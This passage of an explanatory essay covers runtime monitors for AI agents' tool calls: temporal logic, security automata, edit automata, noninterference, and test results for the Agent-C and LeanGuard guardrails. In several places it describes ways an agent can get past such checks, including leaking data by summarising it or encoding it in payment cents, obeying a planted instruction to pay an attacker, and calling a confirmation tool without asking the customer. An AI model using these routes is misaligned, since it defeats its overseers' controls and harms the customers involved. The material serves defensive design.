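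The new grader verifies a transfer only if the agent read the protected note, an unauthorised sending call actually ran, and the body of the message matches the note. It compares the note and the body by their hashes, short codes that change if even one character of the text does. This makes a false alarm very unlikely, but the grader can't verify a transfer in which the agent summarised the note. At the bank, an agent could defeat the same test by rounding the balance before sending it to a stranger.

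## Kinds of rule about sequences and what it takes to enforce them

The failures in these tests involve different kinds of rule. An agent that looks up an order before verifying the customer breaks a rule about what must come first. An agent that uses the shop's only permitted exchange on a single item reaches a limit on how often it may call a tool. The bank's leak breaks a rule about where data may go. A monitor needs a different kind of memory to enforce each of these rules, and some rules can't be enforced with any amount of memory.

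### Operators for the past

Rules about earlier calls are easier to compare in a formal notation. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), define the operators PREVIOUS and SINCE, and a third, ONCE, follows from SINCE. Suppose each position in the trace holds one call, and let $\varphi$ and $\psi$ be statements that are true or false at each position, such as "this call executes transfer 17". Then:

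- PREVIOUS $\varphi$ is true at a position if there is a position just before it and $\varphi$ is true there.
- ONCE $\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true now or was true at any earlier position.
- $\varphi$ SINCE $\psi$ is true if $\psi$ is true now or was true at some earlier position, and $\varphi$ has been true at every position after that one, up to and including the present.

A monitor can evaluate all three without storing the trace. For PREVIOUS, it keeps the last value of $\varphi$. For SINCE, it keeps one bit $s$, which starts as false, and updates it at each step $i$:

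$$s_i = \psi_i \lor (\varphi_i \land s_{i-1})$$

ONCE $\psi$ is the case where $\varphi$ is always true, so its bit becomes true when $\psi$ first happens and stays true. Checking a rule about transfer 17 written with these operators therefore takes a fixed number of bits, however long the session lasts.

### Six kinds of rule

The formulas in the table must hold at every step. *Execute* and *approved* refer to transfer 17. *Approved* means that *approve transfer* returned a positive decision, so the monitor needs the tool's result as well as the call. *Read* is an account check, *write out* is a message to an outsider, and *tell* is a message to the customer about the payment.

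| Kind of rule | Bank example | Formula | Least memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Execute transfer 17 only after its approval | execute → ONCE approved | One bit per transfer |
| Forbidden successor | Send nothing to outsiders after an account check | write out → not ONCE read | One bit |
| Forbidden combination | Never check an account and write to an outsider in the same session, in either order | not (ONCE read and ONCE write out) | The set of past calls, here two bits |
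| Limit on count | Execute at most three transfers in a session | number of executions so far ≤ 3 | A counter |
| Obligation | After paying, tell the customer | execute → EVENTUALLY tell | One bit per transfer, to record that a message is due |
| Data-flow rule | Send account data only to the account's owner | send value $v$ to $r$ → $r$ is in $R(v)$ | A label $R(v)$ on every value, listing who may receive it |

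A prerequisite and a forbidden successor both depend on a single past event, with opposite effects. Once the event has happened, the approval permits *execute transfer* and the account check forbids messages to outsiders, in each case for the rest of the session. Neither rule limits how often an action can be repeated, so after one approval the prerequisite in the table lets the agent execute transfer 17 ten times.

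Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives almost the same example of a forbidden successor: a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Schneider points out that the definition of sending must cover every way the program can send a message, and that there may be many, some deep in the system. The bank's definition would have to include payments, because an agent can encode part of a balance in the cents of a payment amount.

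A combination rule forbids the reverse order too. If the agent writes to the landlord and checks the account afterwards, it obeys the forbidden-successor rule but breaks the combination rule. This extra strictness does little to prevent leaks, since a message can't reveal a balance the agent hasn't read yet. Combination rules make more sense where either order does harm.

Conflict-of-interest rules can depend on which files someone has already opened. Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall policy, from 1989, stops a consultant from advising a company after seeing inside information about its competitor. It groups competing companies into classes. A consultant may open a company's file if they have already opened one from that company, or if they have opened none from any company in its class. Suppose the bank's agent serves two supermarkets and an airline. Once it reads either supermarket's file,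 it can no longer read the other's, but it can still read the airline's. With an allowlist, someone would have to choose in advance which supermarket the agent may serve.

As Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, explains, a monitor can enforce the Chinese Wall if it knows only the set of files each consultant has opened, not the order. The same is true of a scheme that classifies a program by what it does. Once a program has opened a network connection, for instance, the scheme treats it as a browser and refuses it access to the user's files. If $H$ is the set of past actions and $C_1, \dots, C_k$ are the sets of actions that each class of program may perform, the monitor allows a new action $a$ when

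$$H \cup \{a\} \subseteq C_i \text{ for some } i$$

The basic form of Meta's Agents Rule of Two fits this formula, with three classes that each contain two of Meta's three properties.

A set of past calls is enough to enforce a limit of one, because the call is either in the set or not. It can't enforce higher limits, because a second identical call leaves the set unchanged, so the monitor can't distinguish two payments from three. To limit the total amount, the monitor needs a running sum. A cap of $1,000 per session would have stopped John's agent after two refunds of $499. Schneider notes that a sum can in principle outgrow any fixed storage, but he expects real systems' policies to need only a modest amount of storage.

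Data-flow rules need the most bookkeeping, because the monitor has to follow information as it passes from one value to another. When a program computes a new value from $v$ and $w$, only people entitled to both should receive the result:

$$R(f(v, w)) = R(v) \cap R(w)$$

If only the customer may see the balance, but the customer and the landlord may both see the payment date, then a message containing the balance and the date may go only to the customer. A monitor can enforce this if it can track which values went into the message. It can't track them when a language model writes the message, so a cautious monitor has to treat the message as if it drew on everything the model has read, which in effect applies a single label to the whole agent.

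Fong analyses an older policy of this type, Biba's low-water-mark policy, which protects the trustworthiness of data rather than its secrecy. Every program and object has a trust level. A program that reads a less trusted object drops to that object's level, and it may write only to objects at or below its own level. At the bank, an agent that had read a stranger's reference line could no longer change a transfer. Fong shows that it is enough to remember the set of objects a program has read, because its level depends only on that set. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, describes the objective of the Chinese Wall as preventing information flows that cause conflicts of interest. The Wall is thus a combination rule used as a rough substitute for a data-flow rule. The substitute is rough because the Wall keeps the consultant away from the second supermarket's file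 even if they would never have passed anything on.

### When the set of past calls is not enough

The altered-amount trace is harder to stop than the early transfer. Compare two sessions:

1. approve transfer 17; change its amount; execute it
2. change the amount of transfer 17; approve it; execute it

Only the second session should go through, because in the first the bank approved a different sum. Both sessions satisfy the prerequisite in the table, and both have the same set of past calls when the agent requests execution, one approval and one change.

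Fong's shallow-history automaton is a monitor with exactly this limitation. Its state is a finite set $H$ of past events, and after it allows an event $a$, the new state is always

$$\delta(H, a) = H \cup \{a\}$$

An automaton that records only which actions have occurred, not their order, can enforce plain prerequisites. But in the two sessions above, it is in the same state when the agent attempts *execute transfer*, so it must allow the transfer in both sessions or block it in both. Fong proves the limitation with an abstract policy that permits only the sequences $abcd$ and $badc$ and their beginnings. The automaton's state is $\{a, b\}$ after both $ab$ and $ba$, so if it allows both permitted sequences, it must also allow $abdc$, which the policy forbids.

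The bank's rule needs SINCE:

$$\text{execute} \rightarrow (\lnot\,\text{change SINCE approved})$$

In the first session, the approval sets the SINCE bit to true and the change sets it back to false, so the monitor blocks the execution. In the second, the change leaves the bit false, the approval sets it to true, and the monitor allows the execution. The rule is about order, but one bit per transfer is enough to enforce it. The set-based monitor can store more than one bit but still can't enforce the rule, because it can never remove anything from its set.

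Fong also considers automata that can forget. Their new state is $(H \cup \{a\}) \setminus f(H, a)$, where the function $f$ determines which past events to erase. If a change of amount erases the approval, the monitor can tell the two sessions apart, because the first reaches *execute transfer* with only the change on record and the second with both the change and the approval.

A set can also be enough if its events contain more detail. Fong notes that if every event carries its position in the sequence, a monitor that keeps a set can enforce any rule that one with a full history can. For the bank, recording the sum with each approval would be enough. The monitor would then allow *execute transfer* only if its set contained an approval of transfer 17 for the sum now pending. The monitor would have to look up the pending sum, because it isn't an argument of the call.

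The difficulty arises because *change amount* can come before or after an approval. In a strict pipeline, where each step happens at most once and always in the same order, the set of completed steps shows how far the work has got. Fong shows that a shallow-history automaton can enforce such a pipeline, but must be able to forget past steps if the pipeline contains a loop, such as "approve, change, approve again".

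Some rules do require the monitor to remember the order of actions. Basin and colleagues describe a policy under which, after a failure, a system must undo its actions in reverse order before continuing. If the bank's agent had raised an amount from $400 to $600 and then to $900, it would have to restore $600 and then $400. To check this, the monitor needs an ordered list of all the changes not yet undone. Because that list can grow with the session, no fixed number of states is enough for sessions of every length.

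### A monitor for the transfer

Schneider calls a monitor of this kind a security automaton. Its transition function gives the next state for each state and action. If the current state has no transition for the action the program is about to take, the monitor stops the program.

The automaton below enforces the bank's SINCE rule, requires an identity check, and limits transfer 17 to a single payment. Each cell gives the state after the call.

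| Current state | *verify identity* passes | *approve transfer* succeeds | *change amount* | *execute transfer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified (start) | Verified | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Verified | Verified | Approved | Verified | Blocked |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Verified | Paid |
| Paid | Paid | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

If approval is refused, an approved transfer returns to the verified state. A failed identity check and calls to the other two tools do not change the state.

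In the correct trace, transfer 17 goes from unverified to verified, then approved, then paid. The early transfer fails because the agent requests execution when the transfer is verified but not yet approved. In the altered-amount trace, changing the amount moves the transfer from approved back to verified, so the monitor blocks the later execution. The bank can still raise the amount for a customer who changes their mind, if it approves the new amount.

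The leak gets through because the table has no column for messages. The bank could add more states, but Schneider recommends several simple automata over a single large one. To enforce both rules, the bank would run a second automaton for the forbidden-successor rule alongside the first and block any call that either rejects.

Schneider's monitor terminates the program, whereas a tool guardrail usually rejects one call and lets the agent try something else. He also considers this variant, and finds that letting the monitor notify the program doesn't enlarge the class of policies it can enforce.

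### Why halting enforces only safety properties

All the rules in the bank's table of states are safety properties, which means that every violation shows at a definite point in the trace and no later step can undo it. If $P$ is the set of permitted traces and $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of a trace $\sigma$, then $P$ is a safety property when

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \; \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

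Here $\tau$ is any continuation. Once the agent has executed an unapproved transfer, no continuation can make the trace acceptable. Prerequisites, forbidden successors, forbidden combinations and count limits are all rules of this type. A data-flow rule is too, if the monitor checks labels each time the agent sends something.

The obligation to tell the customer is a liveness property. Whatever the agent has done so far, it can still satisfy the rule by sending the message next, so no finite trace permanently violates it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) states that every rule about individual traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "Pay only after approval, and then tell the customer", the part before the comma is the safety property and the part after it is the liveness property.

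Schneider argues that a monitor which can only watch a program and halt it enforces nothing but safety properties. His argument has three steps:

1. The monitor sees one execution, so the rule must judge each trace without reference to other traces.
2. The monitor can't see the future. If the trace so far is unacceptable but a later step could repair it, the program might stop before taking that step. The monitor must therefore reject the trace now, and with it every continuation.
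3. Any rejection must come after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets these conditions fits the definition of a safety property. The second step is why obligations fail. Suppose the agent asks to execute transfer 17. If the monitor allows it, the agent may then stop without telling the customer. If the monitor blocks it for that reason, it must block every payment, including those the agent would have followed with a message.

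A halting monitor can enforce part of the obligation. In one of Schneider's examples, a seller who has received payment may do nothing except provide the service. The bank's version uses PREVIOUS:

$$\text{PREVIOUS execute} \rightarrow \text{tell}$$

After a payment, the monitor blocks every call except the message to the customer. The agent can still stop without sending the message, but it can't move on to other work first.

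A deadline turns the obligation into a safety property, since a missed deadline is a definite violation. A monitor can enforce "Tell the customer within five calls of the payment" by halting the agent before it exceeds the limit. The halted agent hasn't broken the rule, but the customer still hasn't received a message, so the formal guarantee is less useful to the bank than it sounds.

### Actions the monitor can only observe

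If the deadline is three minutes instead of five calls, the monitor can't even enforce the rule formally, because it can't stop the clock. Schneider noticed that some safety properties are unenforceable for this reason. Basin and colleagues developed a general theory that separates actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks and failures.

They compare two rules. The first forbids any login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by blocking the login, even though it cannot prevent the failure or stop time from passing. The second requires a system to deliver within three time units of a request. A monitor cannot enforce this rule, because it is broken when the time runs out, and by then the monitor can do nothing. The bank can therefore enforce "no transfers for three minutes after a failed identity check" but not "a confirmation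 within three minutes of every payment".

A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an action the monitor can block. Basin and colleagues prove that a rule is enforceable exactly when it meets this condition and two technical ones. The technical conditions are that a computer can decide whether a given trace is the beginning of a permitted one, and that the empty trace is permitted.

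Whether a rule passes this test can depend on its wording. Suppose an employee can also change the amount from a terminal, and the agent's monitor can detect the change but not prevent it. The monitor can't enforce "nobody may change the amount after approval", because the employee's change itself breaks the rule. But it can enforce "the agent may not execute a transfer whose amount has changed since its approval", because this rule is broken only at *execute transfer*, which the monitor can block. The bank should write its rules so that the last step of every violation is one of the agent's own calls.

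A monitor can enforce the undo policy if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them. In that case, a second failure might occur halfway through the undoing, which the policy doesn't permit.

If a company writes a rule as an automaton with finitely many states, a program can determine whether the rule is enforceable and, if so, construct the monitor. Basin and colleagues show that deciding enforceability is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can take exponential time on large automata, although they can easily handle one with four states. They also prove that no program can decide enforceability for every automaton with an unlimited stack, which the undo policy needs.

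### Changing the sequence instead of stopping it

A monitor might enforce more rules if it could do more than halt the agent. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four types of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do both.

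Ligatti and colleagues require that the sequence a monitor outputs always obeys the rule, and that the monitor doesn't disturb a program that already obeys it. How much a monitor gains from the extra powers depends on what counts as a disturbance.

Under the strict definition, the monitor must let each action of an obedient program through before it considers the next. If the program can attempt actions in any order, all four types of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties. Being able to drop or add actions doesn't help, because the monitor must decide on each action before it considers the next. If a trace is unacceptable so far but could still become acceptable, the monitor must alter it in case the program stops, but must leave it alone in case the program continues correctly.

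Ligatti and colleagues' looser definition requires only that the altered sequence be equivalent to the original. Under this definition, an edit automaton can enforce any rule about individual finite traces. It holds back the program's actions until they form an acceptable sequence and then releases them. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. The automaton holds back the first half of each deal until the second half arrives, then lets the taking and the payment through together. If the second half never arrives, the automaton never releases the first.

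The bank could meet its obligation to the customer this way by having the monitor hold back *execute transfer* until the agent had written the confirmation, and then release both. If the agent stopped before writing it, no money would move. As long as the bank's systems carried out both actions, every customer whose transfer went through would get the confirmation.

But the agent would have to write the confirmation before it knew whether the payment had succeeded. Ligatti and colleagues say that the strict definition is often the right one for interactive programs, where an action must return a value before the program can continue. Tool calls are usually like this, because the model reads each result before it chooses the next call. If a monitor holds back *check account* at all, the agent has no result to work from. The bank therefore can't use everything that the theorem about edit automata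 shows is possible.

Adding actions is more practical. After each payment, the monitor could send a standard confirmation itself, whether or not the agent was going to send one. In a similar example from Ligatti and colleagues, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor. If a passenger boards without having shown one, the monitor inserts the action of showing it to the driver, which does no harm if the passenger shows it again later. A second confirmation is also harmless, but a second payment is not, so the bank should let its monitor insert only actions that are safe to repeat. The monitor must also be able to perform them, and Ligatti and colleagues point out that it may lack a necessary key or password.

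### Rules that compare possible traces

Both Schneider's argument and the theorem about edit automata concern rules that can be checked against one trace at a time, but some rules about information can't be checked that way. Suppose the customer asks the agent to tell the landlord when the rent will arrive. The agent checks the account and writes "on Friday". Whether this reveals anything about the balance depends on what the agent would have written if the balance had been different. If it would have written "on Friday" in any case, the landlord learns nothing, but if it would have written "today" for a richer customer, he can infer that money is short. The trace is the same in both cases, so a monitor that sees only the trace can't distinguish them.

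The requirement here is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined for computers whose users have different clearances. Commands from users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. For the bank, nothing the landlord observes may depend on the balance.

Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where a system is the set of all the traces it could produce. One version of noninterference, called observational determinism, compares every pair of traces $t$ and $t'$ in a system $T$:

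$$\forall t, t' \in T : \quad t[0] =_L t'[0] \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'$$

If two traces look alike at the start to an observer with low clearance, they must look alike throughout. This is too strict for a language model that picks its words with some randomness, because two runs can differ even when the balance is the same. A version for such systems requires that for any two possible traces, there is a third possible trace with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. The landlord could then have seen the same thing whatever the secret was. The monitor still can't check this from one trace, because it depends on which other traces are possible.

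Blocking more calls can also cause a violation. Schneider notes that ruling out further executions never violates a safety property, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can violate a hyperproperty. Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and chooses among the three unpredictably. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the first two options adds no new outputs, but the system then always reveals the secret. A guardrail at the bank could have a similar effect if it blocked messages to the landlord only when the balance was low, because he could then infer something about the balance from not receiving one.

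*Runtime Verification of Hyperproperties for Deterministic Programs* (Pinisetty, Schneider and Sands, 2018) studies how to check rules of this kind, including noninterference, while a program runs. It describes existing algorithms for the general problem as very complex because they have to deal with sets of traces. The paper covers only deterministic programs, which excludes an agent whose model samples its words at random.

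A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than noninterference. According to Schneider, monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule of this kind. The forbidden-successor rule is strict enough if it covers everything outsiders can observe, because they then see nothing the agent does after reading the balance. But it also blocks the note to the landlord when the note would have been the same for any balance. Taken literally, it even blocks the rent payment, because the landlord could infer from it that the customer had $400 to send.

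## Checking the order of calls while the agent runs

The four-state monitor for transfer 17 needs so little memory that a company could describe it in a short configuration file. American Express recommends this approach for agents and calls it Tool Sequence Guardrails. A layer between the agent and the company's systems compares each requested call with the state of the workflow and the steps already completed. It makes three checks:

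- The prerequisite check refuses a call if a required step is missing. At the bank, it would stop *execute transfer 17* before the approval.
- The position check refuses a call that comes at the wrong point in the workflow. A request to approve transfer 17 after the bank has paid it has all its prerequisites, but it comes too late.
- The repetition check limits how often the agent may run or retry a step, which would stop a second payment.

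A layer that only records which steps are complete would, like Fong's shallow-history automaton, miss a change to the amount after approval, unless the bank configured *change amount* to mark the approval as incomplete. This problem doesn't arise in American Express' example because no step in its workflow cancels an earlier one.

When a check fails, the layer returns a structured response that names the missing step. The agent can then complete that step, change its plan or pass the case to a person. American Express publishes no test results for the pattern, but tests of two research systems, Agent-C and LeanGuard, give a better idea of how agents perform under such checks.

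### One rule, step by step

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which lets developers write that one call must come before another. One of its rules would have stopped the agent that read out the details of the camera order before verifying the customer. Before the agent calls `get_order_details`, it must have called `find_user_id_by_email`, and three conditions must hold:

- the earlier call found a customer;
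- that customer owns the order;
- the order exists.

Without the second condition, an attacker could identify himself truthfully and then ask about somebody else's order.

In logical notation, a "before" rule has the form

$$\forall t : \; (T_t = P \land \varphi_1) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t : \; (T_{t'} = P' \land \varphi_2)$$

$T_t$ is the tool called at step $t$, $P$ is the tool the rule restricts, and $P'$ is the tool that must be called first. The condition $\varphi_1$ selects the calls the rule applies to, in this case all of them, and $\varphi_2$ contains the three conditions above.

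Agent-C enforces the rule like this:

1. The model proposes a call to `get_order_details` with an order number.
2. Agent-C reads the facts that the rule needs from the shop's database, such as who owns the order. The tools' developers supply read-only functions for this purpose.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace as an event. A complete event contains the tool, the arguments, the database facts just before the call, and the tool's result.
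4. It translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that works out whether any values can make a formula true.
5. If the solver finds such values, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

If $\tau$ is the trace so far, $c$ the proposed call and $\Psi$ the rules, the test is

$$\text{allow } c \iff (\tau \text{ followed by } c) \land \Psi \text{ is satisfiable}$$

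The solver therefore searches for a way to continue the session that obeys all the rules. There is none for the camera order, because the trace contains no identity check and later calls cannot insert one earlier in the trace.

If the approval's result includes the amount, a similar rule at the bank could compare it with the pending amount and stop an altered amount without using the SINCE operator.

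Agent-C replaces a rejected call differently for open and commercial models. With an open model, it has access to the probability of each possible next word, so it returns to the start of the tool's name and generates again, penalizing the choice that failed. Commercial suppliers don't expose these probabilities, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. If several attempts fail, it records an error message, which the model reads on its next turn. In one test, Agent-C rejected an attempt by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to look up an order. The model then looked up the customer by name and postcode, which the shop's policy also accepts, and completed the exchange.

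Both methods enforce the rules equally well, but Qwen3-8B completed more of the shop's tasks when Agent-C went back (42.1%) than when it sent the prompt again (36.5%). Going back also cut the average number of tokens the model generated each time Agent-C ran it from 600 to 359.

### What perfect conformance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. They added 34 hostile tasks, in which the simulated customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's reservation.

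| | Sonnet 4.5 alone | Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance, all tasks | 77.4% | 100% | 83.7% | 100% |
| Shop, ordinary tasks | 93.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Airline, ordinary tasks | 70.0% | 100% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Shop, hostile tasks | 23.5% | 100% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Airline, hostile tasks | 47.1% | 100% | 78.4% | 100% |
| Utility, overall | 71.8% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
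| Utility, shop | 76.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Utility, airline | 42.0% | 43.5% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Without guardrails, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both followed all the rules about 86% of the time on ordinary tasks. GPT-5's higher overall conformance comes entirely from the hostile tasks, where Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules far more often.

A guardrail that only rejects calls can raise utility partly because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules. An unguarded agent that processes a return without identifying the customer gets no credit, but with Agent-C it may identify the customer first and get full credit. The overall utility figures are hard to reconcile with the separate figures for the shop and airline tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks, the separate figures average 66.1% without Agent-C and 69.3% with it for Sonnet 4.5, and 61.0% and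 64.3% for GPT-5. The gain is three to five percentage points whether it is calculated from the overall figures or from these averages.

The perfect conformance scores are less surprising because Agent-C runs a tool only if the trace still obeys the rules, and Kamath and colleagues prove that this holds for every call it lets through. A score of 100% on those rules therefore confirms that the program works as designed, but not that the rules express everything the shop's policy requires.

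The shop's policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before any change to an order. To enforce this, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval in the trace. A cancellation must come after a call to this tool. But the agent makes the call itself, and the rule doesn't check what the customer said, so a model that calls `action_confirmed` without asking anyone still satisfies the rule. For this part of the policy, 100% means that the agent always recorded a confirmation, whether or not the customer gave one.

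### Two other guardrails on the same tasks

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard, using three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. AgentSpec is a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an action to take when the condition holds. DynaGuard is the judging model that failed to protect the camera order.

| Guardrail | Conformance, all three models | Utility in the shop, Qwen3-32B | Utility at the airline, Qwen3-32B |
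|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 35.8% |

AgentSpec's rules are as mechanical as Agent-C's, but its conformance was lower. This may be partly because, according to Kamath and colleagues, monitoring systems like AgentSpec can't refer to facts held by the tools, such as who owns an order. In one hostile task, the agent identified the customer and then tried to look up someone else's order, which a rule requiring only an earlier identity check would allow. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that the facts available to such a check determine which requirements it can express. Kamath and colleagues also translated the policies into AgentSpec's language themselves, and its developers might have written more effective rules.

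DynaGuard wrongly let an agent cancel another customer's flight, but in a shop conversation it rejected so many calls that the agent failed to complete an ordinary exchange. The largest Qwen3 model completed fewer shop tasks with DynaGuard than with no guardrail.

Tasks took longer with Agent-C than with AgentSpec. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 333 seconds on average without a guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. A shop might accept the two and a half minutes that Agent-C adds to a conversation, although the customer would do much of the waiting.

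### When a session ends with something still to do

Agent-C also has "after" rules. The bank could use one to require the agent to message the customer after every payment. This obligation is a liveness property, which a monitor can't enforce merely by blocking calls.

Suppose the agent asks to execute transfer 17. The solver immediately finds a continuation that obeys the rules, in which the agent pays and then sends the message, so Agent-C allows the payment. Every later call also passes, because the agent could still send the message afterwards. The rule has no effect until the model writes its final answer. Agent-C then adds an end marker to the trace, which rules out further calls, and runs the solver again. If the agent has sent the message, the session ends normally. If it hasn't, Agent-C discards the final answer, and the session ends in an error state from which Agent-C provides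 no way to recover. The payment has already gone through, but the customer receives neither the message nor the answer.

Kamath and colleagues' theorem covers only sessions that end normally. This matters little for "before" rules, since Agent-C has checked every call up to the error that ended the session. For "after" rules, however, the excluded sessions are exactly those in which the agent failed to take the action the rule required. Agent-C therefore guarantees the bank that no session ends *normally* with a customer uninformed, but not that every customer is informed.

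The reported 100% is probably weak evidence about obligations, because the shop rules that Kamath and colleagues print all set conditions on what must come before a call, as do most clauses of the policies behind them. An "after" rule can't refer to the result of the later call, so a message that fails to arrive would satisfy it. The language also has no equivalent of PREVIOUS, so the bank couldn't require the message to come immediately after the payment.

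### Written rules with a proof

LeanGuard, the system that Sankar and colleagues built, deals with the problem of consent that Agent-C leaves open. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a language in which people can write a program together with mathematical proofs about it, and a computer checks the proofs. A policy contains three kinds of rule:

- A permit places a call in an authorised class. LeanGuard refuses any call that no permit covers.
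- A requirement adds a condition that must also hold, for example that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange.
- A forbid blocks a call outright.

If $\mathcal{P}$, $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to a call in context $c$, LeanGuard decides as follows:

$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(c) \;\land \bigwedge_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(c) \;\land \bigwedge_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \lnot f(c) \;\land\; \text{no errors}$$

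The context includes the history, and rules can use PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE. A developer can limit these operators to a period of time or to events involving the same customer or order. The bank could therefore write its SINCE rule directly and apply it to the events of each transfer separately.

The last term of the formula matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order is not cancelled, but the database returns no status. A program that only checks whether the status is "cancelled" would allow the refund. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and refuses the refund.

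LeanGuard takes its facts from the database and its own record of earlier events, never from text in a tool's result or from the model's claims. In Sankar and colleagues' main example, a planted instruction leads a shop's agent to try to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard refuses the call because the card isn't on the account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange.

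A confirmation applies only to the action, arguments and database state that the customer saw, and the agent can use it only once. At the bank, approval of a $400 payment would not cover a $900 payment or a second $400 payment. LeanGuard also records each call before the tool runs. If the payment system doesn't respond, the agent can't simply pay again, because the first attempt is already on record and may have succeeded.

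Sankar and colleagues prove that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formula above, under a separate mathematical definition of the temporal operators. This rules out errors in the program that evaluates the rules, such as a SINCE operator that fails to reset, but not errors in the rules themselves. The protection also requires that the facts from the database are right and that every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard. The computer checks the proofs once, when the company builds the policy, so they don't slow down individual calls.

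### Results with five small models

Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the 43 agent tools in τ²-bench's shop, airline and phone company. The five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without a guardrail, with LeanGuard returning only a refusal, and with LeanGuard returning feedback that named the broken rule and gave a hint.

The unguarded agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls, 17 of which broke a rule about earlier events. With LeanGuard the agents executed none, which again follows from the design. LeanGuard's effect on ordinary work is less predictable. The agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without a guardrail, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with feedback. The drop with bare refusals is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.007$), but the drop with feedback could be ($p = 0.21$).

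But the average combines gains at two businesses with a loss at the third. With feedback, task success rose by 2.4 percentage points at the airline and 2.5 at the phone company, but fell by 7.9 in the shop. When Sankar and colleagues repeated the test with one of the models, running each of 100 tasks four times, its success in the shop fell by 11.9 points. A shop owner can expect these rules to lower task success, at least with models of this size.

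LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across the two guarded conditions. Sankar and colleagues classify 411 of them as temporal, meaning that the agent called a tool before a required step or repeated a step allowed only once. Most often, the agent acted before identifying the customer or reading the relevant record. However, 164 of the 411 broke no rules except two that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, one of which allows only a single modification per shop order. The other 247, or 15% of all stopped calls, broke the benchmark's own rules about order.

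This may understate how much order matters, because another 338 of the stopped calls would have changed something without the customer's confirmation. Sankar and colleagues class these as authorisation failures, but a confirmation that must come before a change is also a prerequisite, like the bank's approval. The strict rule on modifications may explain part of the lost work in the shop, but Sankar and colleagues give no results without that rule.

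### What agents do after a refusal

Comparing bare refusals with feedback tests American Express' idea that an agent can act on a structured response. The agent made the same call again and was refused again after 30% of bare refusals, compared with 22% of refusals with feedback. Total blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 with feedback.

Agents also corrected more of their mistakes when they got feedback. Sankar and colleagues count an action as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. Agents recovered 34 of 620 refused actions (5.5%) with a bare refusal and 48 of 526 (9.1%) with feedback. They completed about three quarters of the tasks in which they recovered, with or without feedback.

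Even with feedback, then, agents failed to recover more than nine in ten refused actions. Many of these actions had no remedy. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 refusals by what the agent should have done instead:

| What the agent should have done | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools, not the customer's | 534 |
| Take an earlier step first, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change the arguments of the call | 252 |
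| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

A message that names a missing step can help directly with the 298 refusals where the agent needed an earlier step and the 185 where it needed approval, which together make up about 30% of the total. In the 344 cases where the agent should have done nothing, the best outcome is that it stops trying.

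Feedback is also a reason to be careful about what counts as evidence. A message saying that the customer's confirmation is missing may prompt the model to supply one. This does no harm in LeanGuard, because the model can't create the confirmation. But if a guardrail relies on a tool like `action_confirmed`, the easiest way for the model to comply would be to call the tool without asking the customer.

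Sankar and colleagues tried using Lean to correct calls with the wrong arguments. A search program tests nearby versions of the call and returns one only with a proof that the policy allows it. It found a permitted version for 88 of the 252 calls, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 cases, the corrected call directed a refund to the original payment method. This obeys the policy, but the customer may have asked for something else and should get the chance to object. The search ran only on recorded sessions, so no agent has yet used its corrections.

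### A deployment that could only read

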